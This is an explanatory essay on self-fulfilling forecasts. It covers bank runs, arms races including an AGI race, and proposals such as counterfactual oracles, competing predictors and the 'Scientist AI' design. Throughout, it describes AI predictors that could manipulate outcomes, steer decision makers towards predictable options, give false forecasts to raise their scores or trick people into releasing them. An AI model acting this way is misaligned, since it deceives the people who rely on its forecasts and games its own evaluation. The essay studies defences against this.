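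So the example works for a forecast a year ahead if companies must renew loans before then, or if many of them cut investment in response. Over shorter periods, it can work when many shareholders are in debt or can't afford to wait. It is unconvincing for a profitable company with little debt, whose earnings would be the same at any share price.

### Forecasts of an arms race

Two rival governments can face the same payoffs as the depositors. Suppose restraint is worth 110 to a government if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival arms, while arming is worth 100 if the rival holds back and 60 if the rival arms. Arming is then the better choice if a trusted forecast gives the rival more than about a 14 percent chance of arming. If the rival sees the same forecast or notices the preparations, it has a reason to arm too. International relations scholars call this a *security dilemma*, because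 the steps one state takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe.

If arming against a restrained rival were worth 120, perhaps because the winner could dominate the loser, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and both governments would arm regardless of what anyone predicted. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats arms races as collective action problems, in which choices that are rational for each country can be disastrous for all of them. Both games fit that description, but a forecast can start the race only in the coordination game.

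The current debate is about a race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is generally not worth it even for a purely self-interested country. If so, the race is closer to a coordination game, because each side would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do so.

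They argue that a country that races because it expects a race may cause its opponent to start, which could make racing "a self-fulfilling prophecy". One objection is that if the opponent is already racing, most of the dangers will arise anyway, so joining in adds little risk and makes the opponent much less likely to gain a decisive advantage. They answer that no country is certain to race, and that one country's restraint makes its opponents substantially less likely to race. They also cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither public rhetoric nor the available evidence on investment supports the view that China is racing to AGI.

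Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reach a similar judgement about China a year later, but they find that people in the United States widely believe a race is already under way. In 2024, a commission that reports to Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues also point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. Governments therefore have less direct evidence of what a rival is doing, so forecasts can influence them more.

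Some people who predict a race benefit from being believed. The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use talk of an arms race to oppose regulation at home and binding agreements abroad. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting the idea in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. These claims come from people rather than an AI system. And if China isn't racing yet, the self-fulfilling process is only half complete, because the American belief exists but has not clearly led to the Chinese response that would confirm it.

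Others forecast a race in order to prevent one. *AI 2027* describes how such a race might go. In a passage quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, it denies trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and states, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Axios' *First look* (2026) covers a July 2026 report that warns of a dangerous race to superintelligence and calls for an international deal. The report urges the United States and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

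Whether a forecast encourages racing or restraint depends on which part of the reader's calculation it changes. "Your rival will probably race" raises the estimated chance that the rival races, while "Racing could end in disaster" lowers the expected payoff from racing. Suppose governments come to believe that racing lowers a country's own payoff by 50, whatever its rival does. The payoff from racing is then 50 against a restrained rival and 10 against a racing one. Racing becomes the better choice only when the chance that the rival races exceeds about 86 percent, up from 14 percent.

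But losing control of an advanced AI system would probably hurt both countries, whichever one built it. Suppose both lose 50 if either one races. Restraint is then worth −50 if the rival races, and the threshold for racing rises only to 50 percent. A government that is 30 percent sure its rival is racing would now hold back, but one that is 80 percent sure would still race. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* similarly warns that a country might rationally accept a 10 percent chance of human extinction over a 99 percent chance of losing a war.

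A forecast such as *AI 2027* describes a race and says that the race could be catastrophic. Whatever its writers intended, readers who already think the rival is committed to racing may take the forecast as a reason to hurry, while readers who are unsure may take it as a reason to negotiate.

### What breaks the loop

More accurate forecasting doesn't solve the depositors' problem, because a forecast that a run is certain is already correct once they believe it. A reassuring forecast might prevent the bad outcome, but only in a coordination game and only if people trust it. Changing the payoffs or letting people act together is more reliable.

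#### Deposit insurance

With deposit insurance, the government promises to pay depositors even if the bank can't. If it guarantees the full 110 to those who stay, withdrawing is never better, so the newspaper can print any forecast without starting a run. In this example, a guarantee of 60 during a run would also remove the reason to run, and a guarantee of 50 would raise the threshold from 14 to 50 percent.

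If depositors believe the promise, the government may never have to pay, because no run starts. Diamond and Dybvig argue that a government can make this promise more easily than a private insurer. The insurer would need large reserves to be credible, while a government can raise taxes afterwards, even from people who have already withdrawn their money. The Cato Institute reports that the number of countries with explicit deposit insurance rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after Diamond and Dybvig's paper, and says the paper almost certainly contributed to the increase.

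Deposit insurance has a drawback if bank managers can choose risky investments without outsiders noticing, so Diamond and Dybvig expect that it would need to come with regulation.

A central bank that lends to troubled banks can provide similar protection, but less reliably if it decides case by case. Diamond and Dybvig note that a run can start because depositors doubt that the central bank will help. A predictor could therefore cause a run by forecasting that the central bank won't help, without saying anything about depositors.

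#### Suspending withdrawals and halting trades

A bank can also stop runs by limiting withdrawals. In Diamond's example, the bank could announce that it will pay only the first 25 people who ask for their money early. Everyone else would then get $1.81 by waiting, however many people asked early. Only those who needed the money early would have a reason to ask, so the bank would never have to turn anyone away.

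Suspending withdrawals works less well if the bank doesn't know how many people will really need their money, because it may then refuse some who do. Depositors must also believe that the bank will stop payments in time. Before deposit insurance, American banks regularly suspended withdrawals, and Diamond and Dybvig cite the claim that the Federal Reserve may have made the bank runs of the 1930s worse by keeping banks from doing so.

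The closest thing a stock exchange has to a bank's suspension of withdrawals is a trading halt, which stops all sales for a while. A halt can give buyers time to raise money and check whether a forecast has any basis. But it is weaker than suspension because it doesn't promise shareholders any particular price if they wait, and those who expect a halt may even have a reason to sell before it begins. It is most useful against forced selling and sudden panic, and does little for a company whose lenders are leaving. For that problem, Diamond and Dybvig point to bankruptcy law, which protects a firm from its creditors much as suspension protects a bank.

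#### Verified agreements

Governments in an arms race have no outside insurer, but they can agree to hold back and let each other check. Verification lowers each side's estimate of the chance that the other is secretly arming. It can also reduce the harm from being deceived, since a government that discovers a violation early has time to respond. If early discovery raises the value of restraint against an arming rival from 0 to 50, the threshold rises from 14 to 50 percent, as it did with partial deposit insurance.

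In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather arm even if it knew the other was holding back, so an agreement must penalize violations as well as check for them. If arming against a restrained rival is worth 120 and mutual restraint is worth 110, the expected penalty must be more than 10. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty itself must be more than 20.

Inspectors may find AI projects harder to monitor than missiles, for the same reason that governments find them hard to count. But Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements. With good enough monitoring and penalties, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game. Both mutual restraint and a race are then stable outcomes, and a trusted forecast that both sides will comply could help them avoid the race.

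## Proposed remedies and what each leaves unsolved

Deposit insurance and verified agreements change what people gain or lose by reacting to a forecast. AI safety researchers have mostly tried instead to change how developers train the predictor or what people ask it. An ideal remedy of this kind would remove the reward for making bad futures look acceptable, still let the predictor give warnings that people can act on, and prevent disasters such as bank runs, in which each person responds rationally to the forecast. No proposal so far clearly does all three.

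### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns points only when nobody reads its answer. Each time someone asks a question, there is a small chance of an *erasure*, in which the system hides the answer from everyone. An automated program then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Its reward is therefore

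R′ = I_E × R

where R is an ordinary score for accuracy, and I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if there isn't.

The oracle does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody saw it. An unseen answer can't affect the outcome, so a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. Making a bad future sound attractive gains nothing, because nobody reads the description. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst about the oracle, including that at least one possible answer would trick people into releasing it. Even then, the oracle has no incentive to give that answer if it maximizes only its reward for the current question and can't manipulate the program that scores it.

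A counterfactual oracle can give useful warnings. For the dam that has a 0.8 probability of failing without repairs, it forecasts 0.8. The town then repairs the dam, and the risk drops to 0.05. The forecast is now far too high, but this doesn't hurt the oracle's score, which doesn't depend on what happens after people read the forecast.

This remedy sometimes leaves people without a warning. If erasures happen 1 percent of the time, then among 1,000 such dams, 10 towns hear nothing and about seven or eight more dams fail. Making erasures rarer would save some of those dams, but the oracle would learn more slowly because it learns only from erasures. The outcome must also be checkable. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure.

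#### A forecast of a world without the forecast

The oracle's answers describe what would happen if nobody read them, which may not be what readers want to know. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, which earn between 0 and 25 when the forecast stays hidden. When people see the forecast, a company earns 70 percent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 percent of the forecast. So a company that would have earned 6 gets a forecast of 6 and then earns 7.8. During training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones. An investor who wants a forecast that stays correct after publication needs 10.5, but the oracle's training doesn't reward that answer.

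This gap can do harm when people react to each other. In the earlier example of a bank with a 20 percent chance of a run, a counterfactual oracle would honestly report that figure, which is enough to make every depositor withdraw. The oracle would not be rewarded for causing the run, but the depositors would lose as much as if it were.

#### Several oracles

If people ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, the first oracle may factor the effect of the second's answer into its forecast. Suppose the town does this for its dam, and both oracles have a 1 percent erasure rate. The second oracle forecasts 0.8, since nobody repairs the dam if both answers stay hidden. After 99 percent of the first oracle's erasures, the town reads the second forecast and repairs the dam, which then fails with a probability of 0.05. The first oracle therefore forecasts 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.8, or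 about 0.06. Whenever the town reads that forecast, it does nothing, and the dam fails with a probability of 0.8.

Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore say that people must not ask a second oracle after an erasure. A town can follow this rule, but it can't stop an insurer or a newspaper from using another predictor.

They also propose a *low-bandwidth oracle*, which can only choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. This leaves less room for persuasion, but people still read the answer, so it can fulfil itself. Even a "yes" or "no" could decide whether a bank suffers a run. They say this design is least suited to questions where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely.

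### Asking about a world without predictors

Hubinger and colleagues consider a similar idea for language models that have already learned to predict text. The idea is to ask the model to predict a world in which nobody reads its predictions, instead of training it with erasures. They think this would do much to stop the model from deliberately using its influence, but they doubt that the approach would be safe.

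People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model predicting what happens when they do must also infer why. It might conclude that a deceptive AI system has taken over, and then predict what that system would write. People could provide a more innocent explanation by committing in advance to ignore the answer whenever a random number generator produces a certain number. But the model might still assign some probability to a deceptive system having tampered with the generator.

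Some invented numbers show how strong this suspicion could become. Suppose the model assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance to a hostile system controlling the generator and always making it produce the "ignore" number. If an honest generator produces that number one time in ten, seeing it raises the probability of hostile control to only about 1 percent. If an honest generator produces it one time in a million, the probability rises to 99.9 percent. So people can't make the request safer by making the "ignore" number extremely rare.

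The people in the predicted world may also decide that they are in a simulation if they see something happen that is very unlikely in reality but certain in a simulation. The model would then be predicting the behaviour of people who believe their world isn't real, which may differ from how they would otherwise behave.

A more serious difficulty is that even if nobody reads this model's answer, another AI system might predict what it would have said, and people might act on that. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the model probably has to predict a world with no powerful AI systems. That might be acceptable for a question about a dam, but it would be much less useful for one about share prices in a market full of automated traders, or about whether two countries will race to build AI.

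#### Predicting the past

Another option is to ask the model only about times before it existed. A prediction about last year can't change last year, so influencing readers can't make it more accurate. Hubinger and colleagues note that the model must not treat itself as existing in the past, because it might then still choose predictions for their effect on the outcome.

A model that only answers questions about the past can't directly warn a town that its dam will fail this winter, but it could estimate how often similar dams failed in earlier winters without repairs. Engineers could use that estimate to make their own forecast. This would work for familiar dangers, but not for ones without precedent. Forecasts made by people can also influence events, so this approach doesn't prevent a forecast from causing a bank run.

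Developers could also try to train a predictor to be consequence-blind even when it forecasts the real future, but Hudson and Treutlein know of no training process that would help. Even a consequence-blind predictor could start a bank run by honestly reporting a 20 percent risk.

### Separate forecasts for each action

Forecasts usually influence events by changing what people do. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose a *conditional forecast*, which gives one forecast for each action people might take. In the Covid example from *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, the predictor forecasts with certainty that there will be many cases without social distancing and few with it. Policy makers choose distancing, and cases stay low. Both forecasts are correct, so the prophet's dilemma disappears. For the dam, the predictor would publish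 a risk of 0.8 without repairs and 0.05 with them.

This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the actions it lists. Suppose the dam forecast frightens the town's engineers into moving away, which makes any repairs less effective. The risk after repairs then depends on the published forecast, and there may again be no correct forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that a causal diagram alone can guarantee a correct conditional forecast only if the listed actions block every path in the diagram from the forecast to the outcome.

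In a bank run, the actions that matter are the withdrawals. The conditional forecast "If everyone withdraws, the bank will fail" is correct, but depositors still don't know what the others will do. Conditional forecasts are more useful to someone who can act for everybody. For example, a government could use a forecast that a run is 90 percent likely without deposit insurance and 2 percent likely with it. But if a newspaper printed both numbers before the government acted, the 90 percent figure could start the run.

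#### Forecasts that nobody can check

A conditional forecast is also hard to score, because people see only the result of the action they choose. Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* illustrates this with a hospital's intensive care unit. A certain type of patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. If the predictor reports both figures honestly, doctors provide the care, and its expected log score is −0.500. If it instead claims that 95 percent will die with extra care, doctors withhold the care, so the false forecast is never tested. The predictor is then scored only on its correct forecast for patients without extra care, which raises its expected score to −0.325.

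Conditional forecasts solve the prophet's dilemma but still reward manipulation, because the predictor gains by making the more predictable option look better than it is. A single forecast does no better when doctors give extra care only to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 percent. The best-scoring forecast is then exactly 70 percent, the highest that doesn't trigger extra care.

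A town that repairs its dam has the same problem, because it never learns whether the risk without repairs was 0.8. Conditional forecasts may help a forecaster's reputation by making it clear that the warning applied only if nobody acted, but they don't prove that the warning was right.

#### Three ways to score them

One solution is to reward the predictor for good outcomes. Boeken and colleagues give an example in which one action succeeds 50 percent of the time and another 25 percent. Under the quadratic score, honest forecasts earn −0.25 because the reader chooses the first action. If the predictor claims that the first action succeeds only 20 percent of the time, the reader chooses the second, and the score rises to about −0.19. But if the predictor earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, it averages 0.5 by being honest and only 0.25 by telling this lie. An accuracy bonus of at most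 0.2 would also reward a correct forecast for the chosen action without making the lie score higher than honesty.

This method requires someone to specify how good each outcome is. Hubinger and colleagues object that rewarding a predictor for bringing about desirable outcomes would amount to building an agent, an AI system that acts to achieve goals.

Another solution is to choose actions partly at random and give more weight to the scores of forecasts about rarely chosen actions. If the town leaves a random 1 percent of failing dams unrepaired, it can multiply the scores of the forecasts for those dams by 100. The predictor then has as much incentive to be honest about the risk without repairs as about the risk with them. But most of those dams would fail, and few towns would agree to this. Erasures have the same problem, since they also require people to sometimes forgo an action they have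 good reason to take.

The third solution is to penalise only the mismatch between forecasts and results, like the regret measure described earlier. Boeken and colleagues show how to estimate this mismatch from several comparable cases, with at least two for each action taken. For the quadratic score, the estimate is the squared difference between the forecast and the observed frequency, minus a correction for chance variation. This removes the reward for choosing a predictable outcome. In the hospital example, however, the honest and dishonest forecasts would both have an expected penalty of zero, because each is correct for the action that doctors take. The predictor would therefore have no incentive either to lie or to be honest about the other action.

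### Making predictors compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes scoring predictors against each other, so that false forecasts can lose points without anyone specifying which outcomes are good. With two predictors, each gets its own accuracy score minus the other's, so the two results always add up to zero. If one predictor steers the hospital towards the more predictable outcome, both can score 0.175 higher for accuracy, but neither gains from the change because the difference between their scores stays the same.

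The doctors must also use the more favourable of the two predictors' forecasts for each action, and then choose the action that looks best. Suppose one predictor honestly says that 20 percent of patients will die with extra care and the other says 95 percent. The doctors provide the care, so they can check the false forecast. The dishonest predictor loses about 1.91 points on average, and the honest one gains the same amount.

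This also gives the predictors a reason not to lie together. If both say 95 percent, the doctors withhold care and both predictors score zero, but either could gain 1.91 points by switching to the honest forecast. A predictor that exaggerated the benefits of withholding care, by claiming that only 5 percent would die, would persuade the doctors but lose about 2.38 points to an honest rival.

Hudson proves that with at least two predictors, in every equilibrium the reader takes the action they prefer and the forecasts for that action are honest. In an equilibrium, no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecasts. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and that the reader is a single decision maker with consistent preferences. The second assumption fits a hospital much better than a crowd of depositors.

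Having several predictors doesn't by itself remove the incentive to manipulate outcomes. Hudson proves that among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules remove it. Companies that sell forecasts and earn more when their own predictions are accurate can all profit from a more predictable world, so competition between them doesn't remove the incentive unless someone also penalises each company for its rivals' accuracy.

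#### The experiments

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker received forecasts for all eight actions and was more likely to choose those that seemed better. During training, Hudson deliberately rewarded the predictors for influencing this choice, which is the opposite of what a stop-gradient does.

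Predictors trained on their own accuracy became very accurate about the chosen actions because they steered the decision maker towards easily predicted ones. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first, then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy across all the actions kept rising, and the decision maker did better. The differences were statistically significant.

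In a second experiment, zero-sum training also reduced manipulation in predictors that had already learned it. It worked faster when the competing forecasts differed slightly than when they were identical. Hudson suggests that when the forecasts differ, a predictor has an incentive to get the decision maker to choose the action it predicts more accurately than its competitor.

These results support the theory, but the environment was very simple. The predictors gave probabilities for eight fixed outcomes and couldn't write persuasive reports or choose what to leave out. Hudson says the method still needs tests in more complex environments, especially with real data.

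Identical predictors are another concern, because two copies that tell the same lie both score zero, as they would if both were honest. Each copy has a reason to abandon the lie if it considers changing its answer alone, but not if it assumes the other will always give the same answer. The copies still can't gain by cooperating, because their scores always add up to zero.

The list of actions must also be detailed enough. In Hudson's example, someone is choosing where to have lunch. If the predictors forecast only how much the person will enjoy each restaurant, they can still influence what the person orders. More detailed options leave less room for this. Even with 1,000 options, people would need only about ten comparisons if they repeatedly divided the options into two groups and asked which contains the best one.

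Honest forecasts don't guarantee good choices if the outcomes measure only appearances, such as what the security camera shows in the diamond example.

### Training that never rewards consequences

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose a design called *Scientist AI*. They would train a predictor on a fixed set of records, aiming for the probabilities that follow from those records by Bayes' rule. Developers must never reward, penalise or select a version of the predictor for what its published forecasts cause, so they cannot keep whichever version has the smallest error after release. They can add results observed after release to the records for a later training run, but only as ordinary evidence.

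The records distinguish facts, such as direct measurements, from claims. A newspaper article shows only that someone made a statement, so the predictor has to estimate whether the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will let people ask what is true, not just what someone would say.

This predictor could answer questions about its own influence, so it would not be consequence-blind in the sense used here. For example, someone could ask it how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper printed 0.9. It is meant to estimate such effects without being rewarded for causing them.

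#### How the system chooses a forecast

A separate program decides what to publish. It looks for a forecast q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate, y is the outcome and x describes the situation. The "do" means that publishing q is an action that may change the outcome. This is the fixed-point equation from the beginning, with the predictor's estimate in place of the true response function. If the predictor misjudges how people will react, the published forecast can still be wrong.

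In the bank example, the program would find the forecasts 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Bengio and colleagues require it to choose between them by explicit criteria that people have audited. One permitted criterion is the predicted probability of a specified harm. If that harm is a bank run, the program would choose 0.1. If depositors believe the forecast, the probability of a run would then be 0.1 rather than 0.6 or 0.9. Choosing between forecasts this way wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma.

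If there is no fixed point, the program can choose the forecast with the smallest error. For the town that repairs its dam only when the forecast is at least 0.2, that forecast is 0.2, which leads to repairs and lowers the true risk to 0.05. If the town's response is gradual, the program would publish the fixed point of 0.177, which prevents fewer failures than a forecast of 0.8. The program could avoid this problem by having the predictor estimate the risk with and without repairs, then publishing both estimates.

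The system also has a *guardrail*, which withholds a forecast if the predictor estimates that publishing it would raise the odds of harm too much. Suppose the chance of a run is 20 percent without a forecast, and publishing a forecast of 90 percent would raise it to 90 percent. That would multiply the odds by 36, so a reasonable limit would block the forecast. The guardrail is designed as if withholding a forecast were safe, but withholding a warning about a failing dam could be the most dangerous choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need separate analysis.

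#### What they prove

Bengio and colleagues prove that the ideal Bayesian predictor has a property they call *consequence-invariance*. Roughly, if two futures are interchangeable given what the predictor knew beforehand, it can't favour one over the other.

In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step. If the forecast probability of an upward step is between 25 and 75 percent, it becomes the true probability, so a predictor with a goal could use its forecasts to push the number towards 5 from any starting point. If up and down are interchangeable, a consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because it would have to push equally towards −5. It could still push the number towards zero, which is its own mirror image. Real outcomes are rarely so symmetrical. A bank's survival and its collapse have very different effects, so this protection is harder to apply to them.

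For real predictors, which only approximate the ideal one, Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of getting a dangerous predictor at any stage of training is at most C × R. R is the highest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained predictors are grouped by the size of their errors. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

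The proof is short once one assumes C is finite. Showing that C × R is small is much harder, and Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot can harm 100 users only if the guardrail makes 100 mistakes for each of them. If each mistake had an independent probability of 1 percent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

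Bengio and colleagues stress that their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the illustration gives little reassurance without independence. If the predictor fails to recognise one kind of psychological harm, it could make the same mistake with every user. A single bad harm estimate might be enough to allow a bank run, though the estimate would have to be very wrong to let a forecast of 0.9 through. The theorem also doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

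#### What they assume and what nobody has built

Even an ideal predictor would be safe only under further assumptions. The records must contain enough information to recognise the danger, and nobody must have selected them to steer the predictor's answers. Small increases in risk must also not add up to a large one. For example, if each of 50 forecasts raised the odds of a disaster by 10 percent, a risk of 0.1 percent would become about 10.5 percent, and a guardrail that checked each forecast separately might allow them all.

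Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for a system they have not yet built. They give no complete method for separating facts from claims in the training data, and leave testing several central assumptions to future work. Their safety result covers only one predictor, so it doesn't resolve the problem of several systems predicting each other.

The table compares the proposals, assuming that each works as intended:

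| Remedy | Removes the reward for looking acceptable? | Allows useful warnings? | Stops individually rational runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Yes, if other predictors don't interfere | Yes, except after an erasure | No, and an honest answer can start one |
| Predicting a world without predictors | Largely, if the model doesn't suspect a hostile AI | Yes, if the danger would be similar without AI | No |
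| Predicting the past | Yes | Only indirectly | No |
| Conditional forecasts | No, they can reward making a predictable option look better | Yes | Only if someone can act for everyone |
| Competing predictors | Yes, in equilibrium | Yes | Only if someone can act for everyone |
| Scientist AI | In training, but the choice of forecasts can bring a similar pressure back | Yes, especially with a forecast for each action | Sometimes, by choosing a reassuring fixed point |

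### Whether choosing a forecast is already agency

If a program publishes 0.1 because publishing 0.9 would lead to a bank run, it is choosing between futures by how desirable they are. Hubinger and colleagues object to rewarding predictors for good outcomes, and their objection seems to apply here too, since the system as a whole selects its outputs for their effects.

Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent even if the predictor is not. They argue that any agency should be in a separate program that people can inspect. The advantage is that an auditor can read a rule such as "choose the forecast with the lowest probability of a run" and change or remove it, whereas the goals of a predictor that learned during training to steer events might not be visible to anyone. The rule also has no effect on how the predictor learns, so training doesn't reward the predictor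 for skewing its estimates to satisfy the rule.

Avoiding the choice is also hard, because even a random pick among the three fixed points helps decide what happens, and silence has consequences too. The objection is therefore more convincing against giving the program broad goals and many options than against letting it avoid a bank run. Choosing among three numbers gives it little power, while searching millions of detailed reports for the one with the best effect on society would give it much more, even if every report were accurate.

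#### Whether the criteria judge appearances

The harm criterion is meant to judge the future itself, so the program queries the predictor about whether the bank will fail, not whether readers will approve of the forecast. If the predictor answers accurately, an attractive description can't hide the failure. Some other criteria that Bengio and colleagues permit, such as how closely a forecast satisfies the fixed-point equation, don't judge the future at all. A program that used only the fixed-point criterion would rank 0.1 and 0.9 equally.

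A good harm check could greatly raise the share of accepted futures that are good. In the worst case of the thousand-futures example, 3.5 percent of the futures that readers accepted were good. If a check caught 99 percent of the bad ones and let all the good ones through, that share would rise to about 79 percent. This assumes that the check doesn't tend to miss the same bad futures as the readers, and that the program picks at random from those that pass.

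A program that always chose the future with the lowest estimated harm could do worse. The more futures it compared, the more likely it would be to find one whose harm the predictor had badly underestimated. The program would rate that future as safe, much as readers accept a bad future that is presented well. This wouldn't require any intent, because choosing the lowest estimate favours underestimates.

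Someone also has to define harm. A rule against bank failures might favour a future in which banks survive because they stop lending to small businesses. Bengio and colleagues say that a definition of harm that held up under strong optimisation would arguably already solve the alignment problem, that of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. They argue that their definition doesn't have to be perfect, because the predictor is never trained to satisfy it. This argument is reasonable when the program uses the definition only to block a few dangerous forecasts, but less so when the definition is used to choose among many possible futures.
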